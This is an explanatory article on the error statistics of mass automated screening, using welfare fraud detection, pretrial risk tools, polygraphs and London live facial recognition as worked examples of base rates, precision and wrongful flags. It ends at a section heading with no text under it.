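# Who bears the cost when automated screening is applied to entire populations

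## What population screening is and how its errors are measured

Population screening means checking everyone in a population, without prior suspicion of anyone, to pick out a few people for further action. Most of the vocabulary comes from medicine, where health services X-ray or blood-test people who feel well to find the few who are ill. Governments, police forces and companies now screen data in similar ways. Benefit agencies compare claimants' records with tax records, border authorities run every passenger's booking through a computer, and online platforms run classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) over what their users post. The body that runs the check and acts on its results is the operator, and the output that singles a person out is a flag. Some flags wrongly single out people who have not done, or are not, what the operator is looking for. The resulting burden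 ranges from an afternoon on the phone to the loss of a home, and much of the argument over screening is about who should bear it.

### Screening and investigation

An investigation begins with a reason to look at a particular person, such as a neighbour's tip, whereas screening starts with everyone and identifies some people as suspect. Wilson and Jungner (1968) drew the same distinction for medicine in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a World Health Organization paper that doctors still use as a starting point. A patient goes to the doctor with a complaint, while a person who takes a screening test is presumed well, or at least has not complained of the disease in question. Wilson and Jungner adopted a 1951 American definition, under which screening sorts apparently well people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not, and a screening test "is not intended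 to be diagnostic". A doctor makes the diagnosis afterwards, so a flag in this original sense is only a reason to look more closely.

Air passengers in the European Union are subject to both untargeted screening and targeted searches. Under a 2016 directive, national authorities process the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the Union to look for terrorists and serious criminals. The regime is "continuous, untargeted and systematic", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the official summary of a ruling that upheld the directive within limits. The authorities need no suspicion to check passengers before they land or depart. Once a passenger has travelled, they may go back to that passenger's data only if new and objective evidence raises a reasonable suspicion of serious crime or shows that the data could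 help in a particular terrorism case. They also normally need prior approval from a court or an independent body.

"Everyone" here means everyone in a defined group, such as all recipients of one benefit or all users of one platform. Wilson and Jungner reserved "surveillance" for screening repeated at intervals, and much data screening fits that definition. A frequent flyer, for example, is checked on every trip and risks being wrongly flagged each time.

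### Four kinds of system, and the people around them

Screening systems differ in what they compare. Identity matching compares each person with a list of particular people. The European passenger units do this when they check bookings against databases of people the police are seeking, and a wrongful flag is then typically a case of mistaken identity. Face recognition does the same with a camera image instead of a name.

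Record matching by rule compares two sets of records about the same person and flags discrepancies. The best-known example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a fixed arithmetical rule and no AI. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law professor's study of welfare fraud detection, describes how the scheme cross-matched benefit payments with past tax returns and spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have earned income all year. More than half a million people received automated debt notices.

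In risk prediction, the system estimates how likely a person is to be of the kind sought, usually from data on past cases. According to an Amnesty International report that Gilman cites, Denmark's benefits authority used about 60 AI and machine-learning models for this as of 2019. The Dutch child benefit system, which also had machine-learning elements, is another example. Officials can also write the criteria by hand, as staff do in the European passenger units, which compare bookings with criteria set in advance. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, quotes the European Commission as saying that the purpose is to find people whom the police do not yet know about. In each case, a person is flagged because their data resemble those of people who did what the system is looking for.

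Content classification sorts what people write, upload or send. A social media company that runs a classifier over every post to find threats is screening its users through their posts, because a user can lose their account over a flagged post.

Each of these systems involves an operator, the people screened, reviewers and a vendor, though one may be missing. In the passenger scheme, the operator is a national passenger information unit, and the people screened are all the passengers. Reviewers are the staff who check each hit by hand. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) forbids the unit to pass a hit on to the police unless that review leaves grounds for reasonable suspicion. A vendor is a company that builds the software. Private vendors designed MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment insurance agency adopted in 2013 to find fraud. Like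 Robodebt, MiDAS seems to have worked by fixed rules. Along with the change, Michigan laid off a third of the agency's staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit, and for almost two years MiDAS issued fraud findings with no reviewer.

The remaining group is the people the screening protects, such as travellers who might die in an attack or taxpayers who fund a benefit. They can be the same people who are screened, as air passengers are, but in welfare the overlap is much smaller.

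### Reading the errors off a table

Suppose an operator screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom have broken a rule, and the system flags 780.

| | Broke the rule | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 380 (wrongful flags) | 780 |
| Not flagged | 100 (misses) | 9,120 | 9,220 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that really is what the operator is looking for, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. The other 100 are misses, or false negatives. Wrongful flags are false positives, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged, here 380 out of 9,500, or 4%. Medical writers tend to give the complement, specificity, which is 96% here. Precision, which doctors call the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct,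 here 400 out of 780 (the top row), or about 51%. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 20, and it measures how strongly a flag indicates a real case.

So an innocent person has a 4% chance of being flagged, but 49% of flagged people are innocent. Both percentages count the same 380 people, first as a share of everyone innocent and then as a share of everyone flagged. An operator can truthfully quote the 4% to somebody who needs the 49%, such as a judge hearing the case of one flagged person. A single accuracy figure is even more misleading. The system in the table sorts 9,520 people correctly, which makes it 95.2% accurate, but a system that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate.

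Many systems produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. Wilson and Jungner worked through a blood test for anaemia on 100 people, 20 of them anaemic. If doctors flag everyone below 10 grams of haemoglobin per 100 millilitres, they catch 15 of the 20 and wrongly flag 2 of the 80 healthy people. If they move the cut-off to 12 grams, they catch 19 and wrongly flag 10. The higher cut-off finds four more cases and adds eight false alarms, but the test itself is no better. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), an American study of counterterrorism programs, states the general rule that, with the same data and method, reducing one type of error increases the other. Better data or a better method can reduce both.

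Real operators can seldom fill in the whole table because, as Wilson and Jungner noted, that requires a definitive examination of the entire population. Operators can check their own flags, so precision tends to be the figure available. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), a commentary from a network of digital rights groups, reports that five out of six people flagged in the passenger scheme were wrongly identified, a precision of about 17%. In Michigan, Gilman reports, auditors reviewed more than 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings and found no fraud in 93% of them, a precision of 7%. Neither figure measures misses, which would require checking the people the system passed over. Even that may not help in counterterrorism, where the National Research Council thought it essentially impossible to know that someone is a miss until the person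 has committed a terrorist act.

Error rates also depend on what the operator counts as a real case. Blood pressure and blood sugar vary continuously across a population, so the line between ill and well is partly a choice, and Wilson and Jungner pointed out that the borderline group may be far larger than the diseased one. In welfare, flagging a claimant who was overpaid because of an honest mistake on a form is correct if the target is overpayment and wrong if the target is fraud. MiDAS did not separate the two. Its 93% error rate is the share of its fraud findings that were wrong, and some of those claimants may still have owed money, though not a fraud penalty.

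### The medical criteria, and who gains

Wilson and Jungner gave medicine ten explicit principles for deciding whether a screening programme should exist. The disease should be an important health problem, with a recognisable early stage and a course that doctors adequately understand. The test should be suitable and acceptable to the population. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost of finding cases should be reasonably balanced against medical spending as a whole, and the search should be a continuing process rather than a single campaign. Wilson and Jungner thought the ability to treat the condition was perhaps the most important principle, since telling people about an illness that early treatment does not improve can harm them.

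*Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025) traces much of the list to American publications of the 1950s. In *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018) collected 41 published sets of principles and reduced them to twelve. None of the original ten principles mentions false positives outright. The newer list states that their effect should be minimal and that good evidence should indicate that the programme's benefits outweigh its harms. It also calls for informed choice and protection of participants' rights.

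The assumption behind all this, that screening is mainly for the good of the person screened, holds in health care but not in welfare or policing. A patient whose disease is correctly detected gets earlier treatment, and one who gets a false alarm has at least taken that risk in the hope of a personal gain, and could have said no. A benefit agency screens claimants for the good of other people. A correct flag brings the claimant a debt or a penalty, a wrongful flag brings trouble, and no flag leaves things as they were. Apart from a small share in the general advantages of an honest system, no outcome leaves the claimant better off than no screening would have. Declining to be screened usually means giving up the payments, as declining the passenger check means not flying.

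Medical screening has not always put the patient first. Wilson and Jungner recorded that health authorities introduced mass chest X-rays mainly to stop tuberculosis from spreading, and that the health of the person X-rayed was a secondary aim. Still, people with tuberculosis stood to get treatment. Screening for jobs, the armed forces and life insurance is closer to the welfare case. Schielen quotes a passage, which goes back to a 1957 publication by M. S. Blumberg, on screening that seeks out healthy people, where misses are very costly "while false positives may not be". That is true for the insurer, but a healthy applicant whom the insurer turns away would weigh these errors differently.

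### Why cases without AI count as evidence

Several of the best-documented failures, including Robodebt and MiDAS, involved no machine learning, but they still show a good deal about the arithmetic of AI screening, because the error table doesn't depend on how the operator arrived at the flags. The National Research Council illustrates this with an imaginary system in which "a computer program or a human analyst" scores each person. Either way, there are false positives and false negatives, and a person has to set the threshold.

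Bad data also carries over. The Council reports that even in well-designed studies, such as those of the US Census Bureau, automated record linking could reliably match only about 75% of people. Michigan failed to convert its old files accurately when it moved to MiDAS, and a machine-learning model using the same files would have had the same mistakes in its data.

AI can make it harder to find out why a flag is wrong. A casual worker with a year of payslips could see how Robodebt had distorted the figures. With machine learning, the Court of Justice of the European Union observed, it might be impossible to understand why a program arrived at a match, which would leave reviewers unable to check it and the passenger with nothing concrete to challenge in court. The judges therefore read the directive as excluding self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each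 criterion, without human intervention or review. Verfassungsblog notes that the scope of this exclusion is debatable. A classifier trained once and then frozen does not change its criteria while in use, but it can be just as hard to explain.

Error rates from older systems do not apply to newer ones. The 93% error rate comes from MiDAS, which had crude rules and damaged files, and a well-built classifier on clean data could do far better on both misses and wrongful flags. The older cases are better evidence of how operators treat the people they flag. They also show that decisions can be opaque without AI. MiDAS ran on simple rules, but the letters Michigan sent still demanded repayment without stating the facts behind the finding.

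## How often a flag is wrong when the target is rare

The rarer the target, the larger the share of flags that are wrong, even if the system does not change. The imaginary system that screened 10,000 people, 5% of them rule-breakers, got about half of its flags right. If only 0.1% were rule-breakers, and sensitivity and the false positive rate stayed the same, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Operators who screen whole populations are often looking for something rare, so most of their flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low.

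### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, an elementary theorem of probability, gives the exact relation. Write π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and q for the false positive rate. Real cases make up a share π of the population and the system flags a share s of them, so correct flags amount to π × s of everyone screened. Innocent people make up the remaining 1 − π, and wrongful flags amount to (1 − π) × q. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision:

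precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

Suppose an operator screens 1,000,000 people, 1,000 of whom are real cases, with a system that has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 900 of the real cases and 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent people. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%, so about eleven in every twelve are wrong. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are 999 innocent people for every real case.

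Most people, including some who work with screening tests, greatly overestimate the chance that a flag is right when the target is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI when one outcome is much rarer than the other, cites the standard example of breast screening. If 1% of women have cancer, and mammograms have 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer. Physicians asked for that figure often give the sensitivity instead, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. An official who reads "90% sensitivity" as a 90% chance that a flagged claimant is guilty makes the same mistake.

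Bayes' rule is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write the rule once for the chance that a flagged person is a real case and once for the chance that the person is innocent, then divide one by the other. The overall chance of a flag cancels, which leaves:

odds after a flag = odds before it × likelihood ratio

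In the example, the odds that a person is a target are 1 to 999 before the flag, and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The odds after the flag are therefore 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. Using odds separates the effect of the population (the odds before the flag) from that of the system (the likelihood ratio). *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) uses this form to explain the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of concluding from a tiny false positive rate that a flagged person is probably guilty.

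When precision is low, it is roughly the base rate times the likelihood ratio, so if the target is ten times rarer, precision is about ten times lower. With 100 real cases in the million instead of 1,000, the same system would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 wrongful ones, a precision of 0.9%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), a machine-learning paper, gives the limiting case, in which precision falls towards zero as the target gets rarer while sensitivity and the false positive rate stay fixed.

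### A follow-up test and its price

Testing again can remove most of the wrong flags. If the operator gives all 10,890 flagged people a follow-up test of the same quality and acts only against those who fail both, the second test flags 90% of the 900 real cases, or 810, and 1% of the 9,990 innocent people, or about 100. Precision rises from 8.3% to 89%. In odds, the second test multiplies 90 to 999 by another 90, giving about 8 to 1.

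The follow-up test also clears 90 real cases that the original test had caught, so the operator now misses 190 of the 1,000 instead of 100. An operator who cared most about misses could give everyone both tests and flag anyone who fails either one. That would leave only 10 misses but produce about 19,900 wrongful flags.

The 89% also assumes that the tests' errors are independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails the original test is no likelier than any other innocent person to fail the follow-up. Tests that draw on the same data often break this condition. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged people also fail the follow-up because both tests use the same incorrect income records, about 2,000 wrongful flags remain and precision is only 29%. The same condition applies when the follow-up test is a human reviewer.

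### The likelihood ratio wall

Bayes' rule can also be used to calculate how well a system must distinguish true cases from false ones to reach a chosen precision. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) did this calculation for the risk tools that US judges consult when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. These tools score more than a million defendants a year, and many of the tools add up points for factors such as previous arrests. Unlike people screened without suspicion, these defendants already face charges, but the target is still rare. In most jurisdictions, police re-arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial.

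For a precision of at least α, the odds after a flag must be at least α to 1 − α. Dividing by the odds before the flag gives the smallest likelihood ratio that will do:

likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

If half the flags are to be correct, the first factor is 1, so at a base rate of 3% the tool must flag future offenders at 97/3, or about 32, times the rate at which it flags everyone else. The table gives the ratio needed for each level of precision at each base rate. The figures for base rates from 10% to 1% are Pollanen's, and the last column applies the same formula to the base rate in the million-person example.

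| Precision wanted | Base rate 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 | 333 |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 | 999 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 | 2,997 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 | 8,991 |

Pollanen estimates that current tools flag people in the target group only 2 to 6 times as often as other people. The one direct measurement uses public records on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, scored by a risk tool called COMPAS. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2% of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. Violent reoffending, which these records define broadly, was fairly common at 17.3%, and 47% of the flags were correct. If 3% had reoffended violently and the ratio had stayed the same, 12% of the flags would have been correct.

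For other tools, Pollanen infers the ratio less directly, from published scores of how well they rank people. One county's records can't establish how every tool performs, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than five to reach the required ratio at a 3% base rate. Pollanen also answers the objection that re-arrests among released defendants understate the danger because judges detain the most dangerous ones. Doubling the base rate to 6% would cut the required ratio to about 16, still well above the estimated ratio of 6.

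The name "wall" is slightly misleading, because a tool's likelihood ratio depends on its threshold, and a stricter threshold usually raises it. Pollanen grants that the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern tool, could get past 50% precision at a 3% base rate with an extreme threshold. It would then flag very few people and miss most of the real cases. A weak tool therefore cannot be precise and also find most of the real cases, whether it is a point score, a neural network or human judgement. Pollanen says that the formula is standard in epidemiology, and that the paper's contribution is to apply it to these tools and to add a theorem, the "Surveillance Ceiling", about groups whom the police watch more closely.

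### Why recalibrating the scores does not help

Operators who find that a score overstates the danger often recalibrate it by rescaling the scores to match observed outcomes. If a tool reports a 60% risk for a group in which 10% go on to offend, recalibration changes the reported figure to 10%. The figure is then accurate, but Pollanen proves that recalibration leaves the likelihood ratio the same at every threshold.

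Let S be a person's original score, t the threshold and f the rescaling, which always gives a higher score a higher new value. S is then at or above t exactly when f(S) is at or above f(t). With its threshold at f(t), the rescaled system therefore flags the same people, and so the same share of the real cases and the same share of the innocent. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second, so it can't change either. Some recalibration methods also merge neighbouring scores, which removes some possible thresholds but can't improve on the best trade-offs the original score offered.

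Recalibration can still help indirectly, since a judge who sees "10%" may choose something milder than detention, or do nothing. To make the flags themselves more reliable at the same sensitivity, the operator needs a method or data that better separates real cases from innocent people.

### What AUC leaves out

Developers often report a single measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent person.

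Sensitivity is calculated only from real cases and the false positive rate only from innocent people, so the ROC curve stays the same whether there is one real case for every innocent person or one for every thousand. Pollanen gives approximate figures for the precision, or share of flags that are correct, of a tool with an AUC of 0.70: 70% when half the people are real cases, 25% when a tenth are, and 10% when 3% are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing that summaries built on precision depend on the base rate in a way that AUC does not.

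A well-known illustration comes from the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate, and an examiner infers from them whether a person is lying. The Council's committee was studying the use of polygraphs on staff at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories. It imagined giving a test with an AUC of 0.90, better than it thought polygraphs could achieve in practice, to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

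| Threshold | Guilty suspects flagged | Innocent suspects flagged | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, catches 80% of liars | 4,000 | 800 | 8 | 1,598 |
| High, catches 20% of liars | 1,000 | 19 | 2 | 39 |

With the low threshold, 83% of the flagged suspects are guilty, but only 0.5% of the flagged employees are spies, with about 200 loyal employees flagged for every spy. With the high threshold, the test flags 39 loyal employees and misses 8 of the 10 spies, even though it classifies 99.5% of the employees correctly. Raising the threshold lifts the likelihood ratio from about 5 to about 51, but it would have to reach 999 for half the flags to be correct. The National Research Council committee had to assume a shape for the curve and warned readers not to take the exact numbers literally, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold for any credible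 curve.

In the laboratories' actual programme, 85 of the first 2,000 employees tested showed a "significant response", the National Research Council reports. Examiners cleared all 85 after they admitted minor lapses such as "pillow talk". Some officials counted all of these as correct results, which would make the programme's precision 100%. But if the target was espionage or another serious breach, and none of the 85 was hiding one, all were false positives and the precision was 0%.

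The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, although the tests might deter some breaches and prompt admissions. Doctors can follow up a positive result from an imperfect test with a more accurate one, and airport staff can open a bag that looks suspicious on the X-ray, but the committee found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. American officials still use polygraphs in narrower searches. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) describes a search for people who had leaked information to journalists. Investigators who test 50 people after a known leak probably face a much higher base rate than if they tested the whole workforce.

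### Screening the same people again and again

These figures describe a single round of screening, but many systems check the same people repeatedly. If the false positive rate is 0.1% a day, an innocent person's chance of getting through a whole year without a wrongful flag is 0.999 to the power of 365, or about 69%. That leaves a 31% chance of at least one wrongful flag.

If a screening system wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people each day, a population of one million innocent people will receive about 365,000 wrongful flags a year. If the errors are independent from one day to the next, those flags fall on about 306,000 different people. If the errors come from something that does not change, such as sharing a name with a wanted person, the same 1,000 people are flagged every day.

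In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (2022), Ho, Bissell and colleagues analysed nearly 3 million mammograms from 903,495 American women. Radiologists wrongly recalled women for further checks after 8.2% of yearly digital mammograms. The estimated chance of at least one false recall over ten years of yearly screening was 56.3%, close to the 57% or so that independent errors at the 8.2% rate would give. With newer three-dimensional mammography, the yearly rate was 6.8% and the ten-year estimate was 49.6%. The ten-year figures come from a statistical model because the average woman in the data had only 3.3 examinations.

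The risk of a false positive varies widely between women. Among those in their forties who had the three-dimensional test annually, the ten-year risk was 31% for women with the least dense breasts and 67% for women with the densest. Screening every two years instead of annually cut the overall ten-year risk to between 36% and 38%. A lower false-positive rate in each round also greatly reduces the risk over time. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, a study of Norway's programme, uses rates of 4.5% for a woman's first examination and 2.5% for later ones. From the programme's own data, it estimates about 14,700 false positives for every 100,000 women aged 50 to 69.

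### Counting weak indicators

Wrongful flags also become more common when a system flags anyone who shows enough weak signs of suspicion. In Pollanen's surveillance paper, an imaginary system tracks 1,000 indicators, such as visits to particular places, and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. Because any 15 matches are enough, a wrongful flag is far more likely than a match on 15 indicators chosen in advance, which has a chance of about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>.

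The rule flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 indicators, and there are about 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> ways to choose those 15. The average innocent person matches 5 indicators by chance, and the number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. About 0.0226% of innocent people would therefore reach 15 matches, or 226 wrongful flags in a city of a million. Pollanen contrasts this with a standard DNA profile, which has to match at every position tested. The chance of a coincidental DNA match is around one in a trillion, so a search through a million innocent people's profiles is very unlikely to produce a false match.

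Pollanen tried the idea on census records for 30,162 Americans, using 15 indicators that included self-employment, long working hours, large capital gains and foreign birth. A threshold of three matches flagged 41.7% of them, five flagged 13.8%, and eight flagged 0.31%. The records identify no real targets, so the exercise can't measure precision, and Pollanen presents it as an illustration, not validation. Several indicators were also far from rare; nearly half the people were married, for example. The exercise does show that the Poisson model can underestimate the share of people flagged when indicators are correlated, as income and education are. At a threshold of five, the model predicted 10.0%, compared with the actual 13.8%.

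More data can make the flags more reliable, provided that the operator raises the threshold to match and that real targets show enough indicators to reach it. Pollanen argues that such systems inevitably fail as data accumulate and that adjusting the threshold cannot prevent it, but the argument works only if the threshold stays fixed. With 2,000 indicators instead of 1,000 and a threshold still at 15, the system would flag about 8% of innocent people, or more than 80,000 in a million. If the operator also doubled the threshold to 30, Pollanen's own formulas give fewer than one wrongful flag per million. The gain would be smaller with real data, because indicators that tend to occur together, like those in the census records, push more innocent people over a high threshold than the formulas predict.

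## When the argument from rarity holds and when it fails

Critics of mass screening often move straight from "the target is rare" to "most of the people hurt will be innocent". Rarity alone doesn't get them there. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The target is rare in the screened population.
2. The false positive rate is not far below the base rate.
3. A flag in itself harms the person flagged.
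4. The operator has no cheap and independent follow-up check that would clear innocent people before the harm is done.

If all four premises are true, most of the harm falls on innocent people. The premises about rarity and the false positive rate imply that wrongful flags outnumber correct ones. This happens whenever (1 − π)q > πs, where π is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and q is the false positive rate. For a rare target, the condition is roughly q > πs. The premises about harm and follow-up then imply that most of the people harmed were wrongly flagged. Each premise is a factual claim about a particular system, and some well-known systems do not meet all four.

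### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police park camera vans in busy streets and compare every passing face with a watchlist. Machine-learning software turns each face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to the templates on the list. If a score exceeds the threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the camera image with the person and decides whether to approach.

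Between September 2024 and September 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). They produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were wrong by the count of POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, giving a precision of 99.5%.

The target was rare, since the cameras correctly matched only about one face in 1,500. But they wrongly matched only about one in 300,000, a rate about 200 times lower. The argument from rarity fails here because it assumes a higher false positive rate.

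Newer figures look similar. The Metropolitan Police logs every deployment, and the entries in its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) from 6 January to 16 October add up to about 4.6 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. Officers recorded about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were false, about 98% of the alerts were correct. However, the police themselves judge whether an alert was correct, and nobody counts the people on the watchlist who walk past unnoticed.

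### A similar error rate on the railway

British Transport Police began their own trial in London stations on 11 February 2026, with the threshold set at 0.64, as the Met's was throughout 2026. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the cameras. In August, a spokesperson had told Jaffer (2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*) that no alert had led to a confirmed match. Officers made 13 arrests during the deployments, but the force does not credit them to the cameras.

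The Met ran a trial of almost the same size in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, with cameras on lampposts instead of vans. Officers arrested more than 170 people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The civil liberties group Statewatch notes in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the system gave one false alert in almost half a million faces.

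| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests from matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, all London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met, Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | almost 500,000 | 1 | over 170 |
| British Transport Police, from February 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The two half-million trials made the same number of false alerts, but almost every Croydon alert was correct, while the only railway alert with a known outcome was wrong. If the railway cameras had found matches as often as the Met's do, they would have made more than 300 alerts.

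The watchlists probably explain much of the difference. According to British Transport Police's answers to common questions about the trial, the railway list held only the force's own custody photographs, concentrated on serious offences and left out people wanted by other forces. Officers at the stations arrested four people wanted by other forces, whom the cameras could not have identified because they were not on the list. The Met's list had 15,000 to 19,000 entries in 2026, and its vans went mostly to places the force had classed as crime hotspots. The station cameras may also have missed people who were on the list. The trial's results cannot show whether this happened or whether no one on the list passed the cameras, because either would produce no correct alerts.

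The rarity argument's conclusion is literally true of the railway trial, since the one known wrongful flag fell on an innocent person. But it is a weak objection, because only one person in half a million faced a possible stop, and two members of staff had to check the alert before anyone approached. The money spent and the scanning of half a million travellers without a single arrest are stronger objections. The force nevertheless extended the trial to November and moved some of the cameras into Underground stations, as it announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

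### Why a face says more than a forecast

COMPAS, the risk tool that scored defendants in Florida, had a likelihood ratio of about 4.3, meaning it flagged future violent offenders about 4.3 times as often as other people. The Met's ratio is uncertain because nobody knows what share of the listed people who pass its cameras are caught. If the cameras catch even half of them, the ratio is 50% divided by the false-alert rate of one in 300,000, or about 150,000. At that ratio, most alerts would be correct even with a base rate of about one in 1,500.

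The gap exists because the two tasks differ. Face matching checks whether the person in front of the camera is the person in the photograph. There is already a definite answer, and two pictures of one face share a great deal of detail that a stranger's face lacks. A prediction of conduct has to use facts such as age and past arrests, which are also true of many people who will never offend. Some of what decides the outcome hasn't happened yet when the tool gives its score. Better software can narrow the gap, but it can't supply information missing from the data.

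Face matching needs this strength because the software compares each passer-by with every entry on the list. In 2026 the Met's cameras made roughly 80 billion comparisons, 4.6 million faces against about 18,000 entries, and 17 ended in a confirmed false alert, or one in about five billion. Every added entry creates more chances of error, and it also creates a chance of a correct match if that person is likely to walk past the camera. A force that filled its list with people who live far away would add errors and gain very few matches, so its precision would fall even with the same software.

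### Matched, but not wanted for arrest

The Met's 99.5% is the share of alerts that correctly identified somebody on the watchlist. The privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The police figures partly support this, since 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests (46%). In the 2026 log, 2,880 alerts led to about 1,500 arrests (about 52%). In Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), five deployments between 19 December 2025 and 14 January 2026 produced 42 alerts, none recorded as false, and 14 arrests.

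The Met replies that the list includes people living under court-imposed conditions, such as sex offenders and stalkers, as well as people it wants to arrest. A match lets an officer check that someone is keeping to their conditions. One man on the list had a court order that barred him from hiding his internet history. Officers stopped him in Lewisham in July 2025 after an alert and found a private browsing application on his device, and a court sent him to prison for 20 months. At the Notting Hill Carnival that August, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

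So 27 of those 30 people were stopped, correctly identified and found to be doing nothing wrong. Whether they count as wrongful flags depends on whom the cameras are meant to find. All 30 alerts were correct if the target is anyone on the list, but precision in this small group was only 10% if the target is people who are breaking the law now. The police fairly point out that a court imposed the conditions and somebody has to check them. But that justifies only the stops of people under court conditions, and precision measured against the list doesn't show who is on it. An operator could add any group it liked without lowering the 99.5%.

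The Met's ten false alerts seem to have caused little harm. Officers did not stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. Eight of the ten were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Even a short stop can be unpleasant, though. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified in February 2024 and who joined a legal challenge to the technology, told the BBC his stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive".

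### Housing Benefit, where the target is less rare

Errors in benefit payments are much more common than terrorism or wanted people in a shopping street, yet a system that looks for them can still be wrong most of the time. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to flag claims for Housing Benefit, which helps tenants with rent, for review. It was looking for error as well as fraud, so any wrong payment counted as a correct flag. Over three years, two-thirds of the claims flagged as high risk turned out to be legitimate, and more than 200,000 people faced an investigation they did not deserve, according to reports from June 2024 in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 738*. The database classes the model as AI, though the press reports it collects describe it only as an algorithm or an automated system.

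A weak tool's flags are correct more often when its target is fairly common, but most of them can still be false. Suppose the model was as good as COMPAS, with a likelihood ratio of 4.3. If one claim in ten was wrong, about a third of its flags would be correct. If only one in a thousand was wrong, 0.4% would be.

The model's precision was higher in its pilot. Precision can fall like this even when a model separates correct claims from wrong ones just as well as before. If the model still flagged wrong claims at 4.3 times the rate of correct ones, a drop in the share of wrong claims from 20% to 10% would cut precision from about 52% to 32%. The model may also have got worse, for example because claimants' circumstances changed after its designers fitted it to older cases. Either way, an operator can't rely on a pilot's precision unless the pilot covered claims like the ones the model will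 screen.

There were two wrongful reviews for every correct one, so the 200,000 legitimate cases imply roughly 100,000 claims that did need attention. Whether the reviews were worthwhile depends on how much a review burdens the claimant and on how many errors the department would have found by picking claims at random. If random reviews would have found errors in one claim in ten, the model reduced the number of honest claimants reviewed for each error found from nine to two. The argument from rarity hardly applies to a case like this, and an objection to the reviews has to rest on how the department treated the people it reviewed.

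### Airline passengers and the harm of a flag

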